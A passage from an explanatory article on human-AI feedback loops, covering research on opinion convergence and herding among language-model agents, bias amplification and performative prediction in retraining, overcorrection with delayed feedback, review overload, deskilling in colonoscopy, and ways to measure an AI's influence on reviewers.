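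Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, that held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy summarized all the opinions, and the 100 copies updated their views after reading the summary. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers presented the summary as an expert's and told the copies how much to trust it, and the copies received no new outside evidence. The simulation had no human participants, so it shows only how a group of language models can converge under those instructions.

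### Falling diversity in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from people in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI models over a year through a third-party website. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how closely related these were. Their main analysis covered concepts about morality, politics or religion. Over the year, these concepts became less diverse in messages to GPT-4 but more diverse in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

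The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. The trend in diversity bent downwards at all three switches with enough data. Most other measures showed the same change at the first two, but at the last switch of GPT-3.5 Turbo, four of the six measures showed no significant drop. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after switches, but only two of the drops were significant.

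The method assumes that other causes of change are gradual, so a sudden bend suggests that the switch caused it. But a new version differs from the old one in more than its training data. It may also write differently, handle harder tasks or refuse more questions. If it refused more political questions, for example, users might ask fewer of them, and diversity would fall without any feedback loop.

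Other changes could also coincide with a switch. An election or a school holiday could alter what people ask about, and users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use, but any programs they missed could have changed their requests when the model changed. Following individual users makes it less likely that a change in who used the site explains the result, but doesn't rule out these other explanations. One of the four version switches also has no usable data because of a four-month gap in the GPT-4 records.

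Even if the switches caused the drop, what people ask a chatbot about isn't the same as what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. A stronger test would randomly keep some users on the old version and measure their opinions as well as their messages. The mixed networks of story writers kept their variety, so contact with AI doesn't always reduce it.

### Herding in AI populations

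Unlike private users of a model, AI agents that work together often see each other's decisions. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects populations of agents by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets.

The agents chose among 48 newly generated songs and could read only their titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read those lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations. In each of the other 16, 720 agents saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. Eight of these 16 worlds listed the songs in random order, and eight listed the most recommended first.

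Because the parallel worlds started out the same, differences between them show how much early choices matter. Random halves of the same population recommended nearly the same songs without counts, but different songs became popular in different worlds once counts were shown. For 12 of the 13 models with random order, and all 13 with ranked lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did. Ranking the songs moved recommendations even further from independent judgement for 12 models.

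This study had no human participants, so its human figures come from the 2006 data. By one measure, the agents' recommendations moved four to nine times as far from independent judgement as people's choices had. But the models that reason before answering were only modestly less predictable than people, and three of them were slightly more predictable when the lists were ranked. People's choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds, while the agents showed no consistent correction. The comparison is rough, because people listened to and downloaded the songs and could choose how many to sample.

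Models with higher scores on general tests herded less, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Herding towards a song also isn't necessarily an error, because songs have no correct ranking. Each population consisted of copies of one model that differed only in their assigned backgrounds and musical tastes, so mixing models might help. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) found that discussing their answers helped groups of different models but not groups of copies.

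### When sharing a model helps

When a shared model is right, it can spread the right answer quickly. In the example with 25 reviewers, a model with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 20 would lower the team's squared error from 16 to 9.8. The team benefits if the model's standard deviation is below 8, but with 100 reviewers the limit drops to 4, because a larger independent group is harder to improve on.

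Real crowds usually share some bias, which makes it easier for a model to help. If all the reviewers score 5 points too low and the model doesn't, giving the model a weight of 40% cuts their shared bias to 3 points. The team of 25 then benefits from any such model with a standard deviation below 12.8.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested accurate and biased advice on 991 people who forecast six quantities, such as the number of flights on a given day. Some worked with GPT-4 Turbo instructed to forecast carefully. Others got the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group used an older model that gave no forecasts. Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo reduced individuals' errors, by 24% and 28%, without consistently harming the crowd's accuracy. But one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, seems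 to have confused people and strongly affected the results. These are the errors without that question, in units of the control group's standard deviation:

| Assistant | Average individual error | Crowd error, based on medians |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Careful | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The biased assistant made individuals more accurate but nearly doubled the crowd's error, as in the first example with the reviewers. The careful assistant made both individuals and the crowd more accurate. These results are only suggestive, because the researchers dropped a question after seeing the data, leaving only five. Their description is also somewhat unclear about whether they measured the error of the median forecast or the median of people's errors.

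An accurate model can become a worse guide if it learns from people who rely on it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a social network in which an AI trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting people's beliefs reliably improves learning across a broad range of networks. If it updates slowly enough, some weightings do. Separate AIs that each learn from people who know about a particular topic improve learning in every network the paper considers, and replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. These theoretical results assume that all the information arrives at the start, so they don't cover an AI that gathers new evidence.

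Shared errors also affect the same people repeatedly, which average accuracy doesn't show. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job description that all the firms shared, so accurate firms would also have rejected them. But an applicant whom one model underrates is likely to do badly at firms that use other models too.

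## When does a loop settle, and when does it run away?

A loop settles if each pass shrinks the change from the previous pass, and runs away if each pass enlarges it. For an error that keeps its sign, the threshold is a loop gain of 1, at which each pass leaves the change the same size. But a loop can settle on a large error, and a correction that is too strong or too late can make an error grow.

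### A model of growing bias

Suppose half of all reported posts deserve removal, but the moderation team's reviewers remove 53%, a bias of 3 percentage points. A model trained on their decisions multiplies their bias by *g*. When the reviewers then work with the model, they give its bias a weight of *w* and their own original bias, *h*₀, a weight of 1 − *w*. If *h* is their bias in one round, their bias in the next is

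next *h* = (1 − *w*)*h*₀ + *wgh*

The loop gain is *wg*. If *g* is 4 and *w* is 0.2, the gain is 0.8. The reviewers' bias rises from 3 points to 4.8, 6.2 and 7.4, and each increase is a fifth smaller than the last. The bias stops changing when it equals

(1 − *w*)*h*₀ / (1 − *wg*) = 2.4/0.2 = 12 points

The bias ends up at four times its original size, even though the gain is below 1, because the original bias enters again in every round and adds to what remains from earlier rounds.

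If the reviewers give the model a weight of 0.3, the gain is 1.2 and each increase is larger than the last. Their bias goes from 3 points to 5.7, then 8.9, then 12.8. This growth must eventually reach a limit. Here, the model can't suggest removing more than 100% of posts, so its bias can't exceed 50 points. When the model's bias reaches 50, the reviewers' bias stays at 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 50 = 17.1 points.

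The company can lower the gain by mixing in labels from people who haven't seen the model's answers. If these make up half the training data, only half of the reviewers' current bias reaches the model, and the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.6.

| Weight on the model | Training labels | Loop gain | Reviewers' final bias | Model's final bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Reviewers' decisions | 0.4 | 4.5 | 18 |
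| 0.2 | Reviewers' decisions | 0.8 | 12 | 48 |
| 0.3 | Reviewers' decisions | 1.2 | 17.1 (at the cap) | 50 |
| 0.3 | Half fresh, unbiased | 0.6 | 5.25 | 10.5 |
| 0.3 | Half fresh, biased by 3 points | 0.6 | 9.75 | 25.5 |

The last two rows have the same gain, so both loops settle equally fast, but bias in the people who give the fresh labels affects where each loop settles.

A stable loop can still be inaccurate. With a gain of 0.8, the model ends up suggesting removal for 98% of posts, compared with 100% at a gain of 1.2. Both models are nearly useless, though only the second loop ran away. A company that monitored its system for changes would find nothing wrong with either, because each new model would behave like the last.

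Comparing the model's predictions with the records doesn't help either, because the records come to match the predictions. Veprikov and colleagues call this case a positive feedback loop, although the measured error shrinks. In their model, the differences between predictions and records can instead spread without limit.

### Corrections that overshoot

Feedback that opposes an error can also fail. Suppose the company removes a fraction *k* of an error in each round, which multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. An error of 8 points then develops as follows:

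| Fraction removed (*k*) | Error in successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2 | Shrinks |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2 | Shrinks, but changes direction each time |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18 | Grows and changes direction each time |

The error shrinks as long as *k* is between 0 and 2, which keeps the gain, 1 − *k*, between −1 and 1.

A group can remove 2.5 times an error even when each member is cautious, because several people may correct the same error at once. Suppose five people notice that a model's removal rate for posts is 8 points too high. One changes the threshold, another rewrites the guidelines, a third adds training examples, and the other two make changes of their own. If each change alone would remove half of the error, or 4 points, together they subtract 20 points and leave an error of −12.

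Delay makes overcorrection more likely. Suppose the company learns about each error one round late, perhaps because appeals take months. Each round, it corrects by half of the last error it heard about, which would be safe without the delay. If the error is 8 points when the corrections begin, it goes 8, 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1, 0. The error reaches zero at the fourth value, but the company is still responding to the 4 points from the round before, so it overshoots.

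In this example the error still fades, but a stronger correction would make it grow. With *k* at 1.5, which worked without the delay, the error goes 8, 8, −4, −16, −10, 14. A delay of one round lowers the limit on *k* from 2 to 1, and a delay of two rounds lowers it to about 0.62. A company with slow feedback therefore has to make smaller corrections, even though a long-standing problem tends to create pressure for larger ones.

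### Correcting the wrong decision

These calculations assume that people correct the right thing, which is hard when one result depends on many decisions. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem with a naval battle game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. They analysed data from 26 players, who each played six games of up to seven minutes.

Every minute, players decided how many of their five aircraft would defend their own carrier and how many would attack the enemy's. One AI advised on defence and another on attack. The final score appeared at the end of the game.

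The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence AI tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players who kept the same defensive strategy often delayed their attacks, which affected the score less. After a good game, they were more likely to keep their timing. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed losses on too little defence, so they held aircraft back but didn't change how they defended.

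A correction like this leaves the original error in place and may add another. But the experiment is weak evidence that delay was the cause, because no group received immediate feedback and players could see running scores during the game. The games also differed in difficulty and in the quality of the AI advice, so some players may have been adapting to a new situation rather than assigning blame. Parakh and Feigh asked players what they thought of the advice but haven't analysed the answers. They also identified the best strategy from the scores in the same games.

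### Loops faster than their overseers

Whether people can stop a runaway loop depends on its speed as well as its gain. With a gain of 1.1, an error grows by 46% in a year if the loop runs once a quarter, and about 300-fold in a minute if it runs once a second.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, for example, US share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within minutes. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investor had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its sales target at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

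High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, as if the market could absorb more sales. But there were few real buyers. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while increasing their combined holdings by only about 200.

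The exchange's computers then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised and soon began to recover. No person could have understood the situation and intervened within those 14 seconds, so the only human judgement that helped was the earlier decision to install an automatic pause.

The exchange disputed how much this one seller mattered, and US prosecutors later accused a London trader of contributing to the crash with orders he planned to cancel. Whatever the cause, the losses grew faster than anyone could respond. The programs were much simpler than today's AI.

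### Performative prediction

The model of the moderation team has a single bias and a constant gain. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result for models with many parameters. A developer deploys a model, collects data that the model has influenced, trains the best model for those data, and repeats. Roughly, this process settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

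How weak is weak enough depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity, *ε*, is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. To measure how far the data moved, the theorem uses the smallest average distance by which the data points would have to shift to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- The smoothness, *β*, concerns the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. It is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or a data point move by one unit. A smaller *β* means a smoother loss.
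- The curvature, *γ*, is the least curvature the loss has anywhere, so it measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

*εβ*/*γ* < 1

The left-hand side is an upper limit on the loop gain. If this limit is 0.5, at most 1% of the initial distance from the stable model remains after 7 rounds of retraining. If it is 0.8, getting that close takes up to 21 rounds.

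If the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, many parameter values fit almost equally well, so a small change in the data can move the best value a long way. If the loss curves sharply there, the same change moves the best value only slightly.

Estimating an average leads back to the simpler model. Suppose a model predicts one number, *θ*, for everyone, and training minimises the squared error. The best prediction is then the average of the outcomes. If deploying the prediction makes every outcome equal to 1 + *εθ*, the next prediction is

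next *θ* = 1 + *εθ*

This has the same form as the equation for the reviewers' bias, with 1 in place of (1 − *w*)*h*₀ and *ε* in place of *wg*. For squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal, so the theorem's condition is that *ε* is below 1. With *ε* at 0.8, the prediction settles at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. With *ε* at 1, it rises by 1 every round, and with *ε* above 1, it grows faster and faster.

The theorem guarantees convergence only if all its conditions hold. For each condition, Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining fails to converge without it. In one, the loss is a straight line, and the model jumps between its two most extreme values however weakly the data depend on the model.

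In another example, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least 0.5 and 1 if it predicts less. With repeated retraining, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, like the hospital that kept starting and stopping treatment. This happens because a tiny change in the prediction at the threshold reverses the outcome, even though the outcome doesn't respond strongly to the prediction on average.

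Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that retrains a model of credit risk while applicants adjust features such as their number of open credit lines. In a version with two features, retraining settled near the best model when applicants could change their features only slightly, and oscillated when they could change them a lot. The simulation used real financial records, but a formula generated the applicants' reactions.

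*Dissecting Performative Prediction* reports that no known study has deployed a series of models in the real world and recorded how the data responded to each. Without such a record, a company can't calculate *ε* for its own system. The company also has only limited data in each round. The version of the theorem for limited data requires *εβ*/*γ* to be below 0.5 and guarantees only that the model will end up close to the stable one.

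### When the stable model isn't the best one

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model, which fits the data it produces better than any other model would, from an optimal one, which has the lowest error once the data have responded to it. Retraining can't improve a stable model, but it may not be optimal, because a different model might have produced data that were easier to predict.

In their example, a model predicts an event for two groups, and a prediction makes itself more likely to come true. Suppose the event has a 70% chance in one group without any prediction, and each point the model predicts above 50% adds 0.2 points to that chance. The stable model predicts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the event happens only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because exaggerating pushes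 people towards an outcome that is easier to predict. A developer who minimised this error would therefore have a reason to influence people instead of predicting them honestly.

The two models are guaranteed to be close if the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is strongly curved. Otherwise they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges on the model with the highest error on the data it produces. This happens when *ε* is between *γ*/(2*β*) and *γ*/*β*, where the theorem's condition for convergence still holds.

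### Later extensions

The original theory assumes that data respond to a model's parameters, but people rarely see the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that data respond to the model's predictions, so two networks with different parameters but identical predictions have the same effect. This assumption is more realistic for most human-AI collectives.

Retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest data can also help a loop settle. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that this method converges for a broader class of problems, and it converged faster in their experiments.

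The linear model suggests when a simple version of this would work. Suppose each new model learns from the average of the last two rounds. If the loop overcorrects with a gain of −1.2, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the loop settles. If the gain is 1.2, the errors in both rounds have the same sign, so averaging slows their growth but doesn't stop it. Averaging weakens the response to the latest round, whereas delayed feedback replaces it with a response to an earlier round.

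Another extension drops the assumption that people finish adapting before the next model arrives. Drivers respond to a new navigation app within hours, but loan applicants may need years to learn what raises their scores under a new credit model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes a version of the theory in which the data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. In this version, a loop is stable only if the model has stopped changing and people have stopped adapting to it.

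### Why one pass isn't enough

Glickman and Sharot's face experiment ran the loop once. The network turned a bias of 3 points into 15 and people took on 42% of that, so *g* is 5, *w* is 0.42 and the gain is 2.1. The linear model predicts that with repeated passes, people's bias would rise from 3 points to 8, then to 18.6, and stop at 22.7 once the network reached its cap.

But the same pass also fits a model in which the network always gives the more likely answer, and its 15 points of bias come from calling every borderline set of faces sad. If people then become more biased, the network has no borderline answers left to change, so its bias stays at 15 points unless people start getting most of the clearly happy sets wrong. People's bias therefore rises to 8 points and stays there.

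Both models predict 8 points after one pass, so one pass can't distinguish between them. Whether the loop is stable depends on how much the network's bias changes when people's bias changes a little. In the second model, the network's bias is initially five times as large as people's, but further changes in people's bias don't affect it.

Slow adaptation makes a single pass even less informative. If reviewers in the moderation example moved only a fifth of the way to their new level of bias in each round, their bias after one round would be 3.36 points with a gain of 0.8 and 3.54 points with a gain of 1.2. The first loop settles and the second runs away, but few experiments could detect a 0.18-point difference.

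A better approach is to measure how people respond to AI at several levels of quality. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) had 1,408 people each solve ten knapsack problems with suggestions from models of varying quality. The aim in a knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

The researchers then assumed that the next model would be as good as people's solutions. Model quality therefore rises from one version to the next when people improve on the model's suggestions and falls when they make them worse. The loop is stable when people's solutions are exactly as good as the model's.

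The moderation team's reviewers fixed 60% of the model's errors and made 5% of its right answers wrong, so a model that was right on 80% of reports gave a team accuracy of 88%. If each new model matches the team's previous accuracy, the next two rounds give 90.8% and 91.8%, and the loop settles at about 92.3%. If the first model is right on 95% of reports, accuracy falls to the same level. So if the reviewers' rates stay the same, the first model's accuracy affects only how soon the loop settles.

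If reviewers have other habits, the outcome can depend on how good the first model is. A poor model might mislead reviewers so much that the next model is even worse, while a good one might help them, so that later models keep improving. Sühr and colleagues show that such a loop can have several stable points, some of them far from the truth. A company that compares its model only with its reviewers' decisions can't tell which stable point the loop is approaching.

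In the experiment, people improved on the model's suggestions at many levels of model quality. But they sometimes submitted a worse solution than the one the model had suggested, even though comparing the two was fairly easy. Paying them for better solutions had no detectable effect. The researchers estimated that the loop would settle at about 92% of the maximum value. This is an extrapolation, because nobody ran the loop. It assumes that each new model learns people's solutions perfectly and that people respond to later models as they did in one short session.

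### Changing trust and linked loops

People's trust in a model may change over time. In the moderation example with *g* at 4, the loop runs away if the reviewers' weight on the model exceeds 0.25. A team that starts at 0.2 can exceed that just by getting used to the model. Participants in the face experiment took on more of the network's bias as the session went on.

Reviewers can also keep a loop from running away by trusting the model less when they notice its bias. Suppose they give the model a weight of 0.3 when its bias is below 20 points, and 0.1 when the bias is 20 points or more, which is high enough for them to notice. The bias then keeps moving between about 19 and 32 points without settling, because each time it falls below 20, reviewers start to trust the model again.

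When a collective has several loops, whether it settles depends on all of them together. Qiu and colleagues prove a general version of their lock-in result for any pattern of trust among people and AIs. The outcome depends on the spectral radius of the whole network, which is roughly the factor by which the fastest-growing combination of beliefs grows at each step. If it is below 1, everyone's beliefs converge on the truth, but if it is above 1, at least one member's beliefs never do. Qiu and colleagues also extend the result to trust that changes over time.

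Suppose two moderation teams each have a loop gain of 0.8, so each loop would settle on its own. The teams then start sharing training data, and each team also takes on 0.3 times the other's bias every round. If no new bias enters, initial biases of 4 and 2 points become 3.8 and 2.8, then 3.9 and 3.4. The difference between the teams halves each round while their average bias grows by 10%, so they would agree more and more as both became less accurate.

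## How can a collective keep its human feedback useful?

Fresh human judgement can stop a feedback loop from amplifying errors, but working with AI can make that judgement worse. People may get more output than they can check, fall out of practice, or defer to the AI's answer. Each problem has plausible remedies, but they all take time or reduce accuracy, and most have little evidence from real teams.

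### Too much to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

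Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |
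| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. People therefore gave about as much detailed feedback as before, but it was spread over far more code. If the figures use the same baseline, the number of pull requests without any human comment roughly quadrupled.

Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers weren't unusually likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code. The researchers interpreted this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems reasonable. But these measures miss problems that nobody has noticed yet, and people were examining less of the code. The study also covers only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets.

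Human review has held up better in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined such projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

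A team that can't review everything can check a random sample or prioritise the riskiest cases. Suppose the moderation team's model makes 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers have time to check 200 properly. A random sample of 200 would contain about 20 errors and give a fair estimate of the error rate. The 200 riskiest-looking suggestions might contain 60 errors, but reviewers who checked only those would learn nothing about the 40 errors in the other 800.

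The team could instead check the 150 riskiest suggestions and a random 50 of the remaining 850. If the riskiest 150 contain 45 errors, the random 50 would turn up about three more and give a rough estimate of the error rate among the unchecked suggestions. When the company retrains the model, each of those 50 should count 17 times (850/50), or risky cases will dominate the training data. The unchecked suggestions should stay marked as unchecked, because the lack of a correction doesn't mean anyone approved them.

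In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. The survey didn't measure whether this helped them catch more errors. He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, but they didn't test this advice.

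Asking people for less feedback may also help. On X, every revision of a note needed new ratings, and fewer of the original raters returned each time.

### Losing the skill to correct

The best-known evidence that AI can erode skill comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI for spotting polyps, then used it for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after.

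The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI, so something else could have caused the drop in detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon. However, the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, so that difference should have raised detection slightly instead of lowering it.

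The detection rate with the AI was 25.3%, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. This was 2.9 points higher than the unaided rate in the same period, but 3.1 points lower than the earlier unaided rate. Either difference could be due to chance, but they show how a loss of skill can make an AI look useful when it is compared only with unaided performance in the later period.

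Two other studies found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the period with AI and 27.2% after it. For the inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this increase disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy.

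The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI when the researchers tested them, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, which would fit both studies. But the Norwegian result for experienced doctors is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about five points. The two studies also share an author, Yuichi Mori.

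The other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed a Japanese centre for three years. Half of its examination rooms had the AI, and detection in the rooms without it didn't decline. A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the AI draws attention to trivial growths. If so, a test of skill that counts every adenoma equally could miss the most important losses.

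The obvious remedy is for people to practise regularly without the AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, recommends that training preserve unaided skills, though it found no direct evidence of deskilling in that field. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees who practised suturing with AI guidance outperformed a control group in sessions without it. The guidance didn't make them dependent on it, but the study can't show whether the unguided sessions helped.

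The Polish study also suggests that practicing without AI may not be enough to maintain skill. Its doctors still performed many colonoscopies without AI, yet their unaided detection apparently fell. Practice may need to include feedback on what people missed, which a routine colonoscopy rarely provides.

If the moderation team is right on 76% of reports with the model and its reviewers are right on 70% without it, having the reviewers handle a tenth of reports unaided means 0.6 fewer correct decisions per 100 reports. Using old reports with known answers instead would avoid this loss and give the reviewers immediate feedback, but it would leave them less time for new reports.

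### Deferring to the answer on the screen

Even skilled reviewers can let a wrong suggestion through. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

In one study, some participants only had to mark a suggested figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Having to enter a correction made people reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Overall accuracy was 68% with this extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. So making suggestions easier to reject doesn't automatically make a team more accurate. Easier rejection may still be worthwhile if a second person checks the rejections, because that person can restore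 a right figure that was rejected, whereas a wrong figure that everyone accepts enters the records without another check.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, which is a reason to include some sceptics among the reviewers. Reviewers also seem to need knowledge that a change to the screen can't provide. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

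*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that a model had answered with low confidence, 46 of them correctly and 76 incorrectly. Showing people the model's top two answers made them much more accurate on the questions it had got right but hardly helped on the ones it had got wrong. Giving people parts of the problem to solve without showing them the model's answers didn't produce this imbalance.

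A simpler remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. When the AI was wrong, trainees who judged first were more accurate than those who saw its recommendation first, and less likely to repeat its mistake. Those who saw the wrong recommendation first did worse than trainees without any AI. When the recommendation was good, both groups did better than trainees without AI.

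Having people judge before they see an AI's advice takes longer and can make them reject good advice. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they came first, and people who had already read customers' reviews often didn't change their opinion. In an exploratory analysis of only 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that when an AI's answer differed from theirs, people adopted it 81.8% of the time if they had little confidence in their own answer and 35.9% of the time if they were most confident. This pattern is helpful only if people's confidence is well founded.

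Just asking people to reflect seems to help less. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), asking people how confident they were in their own answers didn't significantly improve how well they distinguished good advice from bad. People who were asked questions that encouraged them to examine the AI's reasoning tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer protects only the current answer from its influence. Participants in the face and dot experiments answered first, but their answers still drifted towards the AI's over many trials. A company that records first answers can at least detect this drift if it can compare them with something the AI hasn't influenced.

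### Measuring the AI's influence

Agreement between a reviewer and a model doesn't show whether the reviewer relied on the model or reached the same answer independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore argues for comparing joint decisions with human decisions that the AI hasn't influenced.

A company can collect independent judgments by hiding the model's answer on a random share of cases. The software still stores the answer, but the reviewer decides without seeing it. Later, people who have seen neither the model's answer nor the reviewer's decision establish the right answer for these cases and for a random sample of the others. Because the hidden cases are chosen at random, differences between the two sets should come from seeing the model's answer.

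The first thing to compare is the error rate. With an error rate of *p* and *n* withheld cases, its standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At an error rate of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 withheld cases and 1 point with 900. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, the company would need about 1,800 withheld cases and a much larger number with the answer shown. It would need even more if the same few reviewers made all the decisions, because one person's errors tend to be similar.

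The direction of the errors matters as well. Suppose reviewers make 10 errors per 100 reports whether or not they see the model's answer. They wrongly remove 5 posts and wrongly keep 5 when they don't see it, but wrongly remove 8 and wrongly keep 2 when they do. Seeing the answer has biased them towards removal without changing their error rate.

Finally, the company can measure how far errors coincide. If several reviewers judge the same posts, it can compare the error correlation between them with and without the model's answer. Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.8 independent ones, but with a correlation of 0.5 they count as only 1.7. It can also check how often reviewers repeat the model's mistakes. An invented example shows what this could reveal:

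| Reviewers | Model's answer | Share of the model's errors they also make |
|---|---|---|
| Before they start using the model | Hidden | 30% |
| After a year with the model | Hidden | 45% |
| After a year with the model | Shown | 65% |

The 20-point difference between the last two rows comes from seeing the answer. The 15-point difference between the first two could come from drift, loss of skill, or other changes during the year, such as harder cases. Withholding the answer can't reveal this difference unless the company measured its reviewers before they started. If the model is wrong on a fifth of reports, 900 withheld cases include only about 180 of its errors, so these shares have a standard error of almost 4 points.

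If withholding the model's answer lowers accuracy from 76% to 70%, doing so in 900 cases leads to about 54 fewer correct decisions. The company can avoid most of this loss by recording the reviewer's unaided decision and then showing the model's answer before anyone acts on the post. But reviewers who know help is coming may try less hard the first time. A hospital should be especially careful about withholding an alert that could save a patient.

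### Labels, weights and updates

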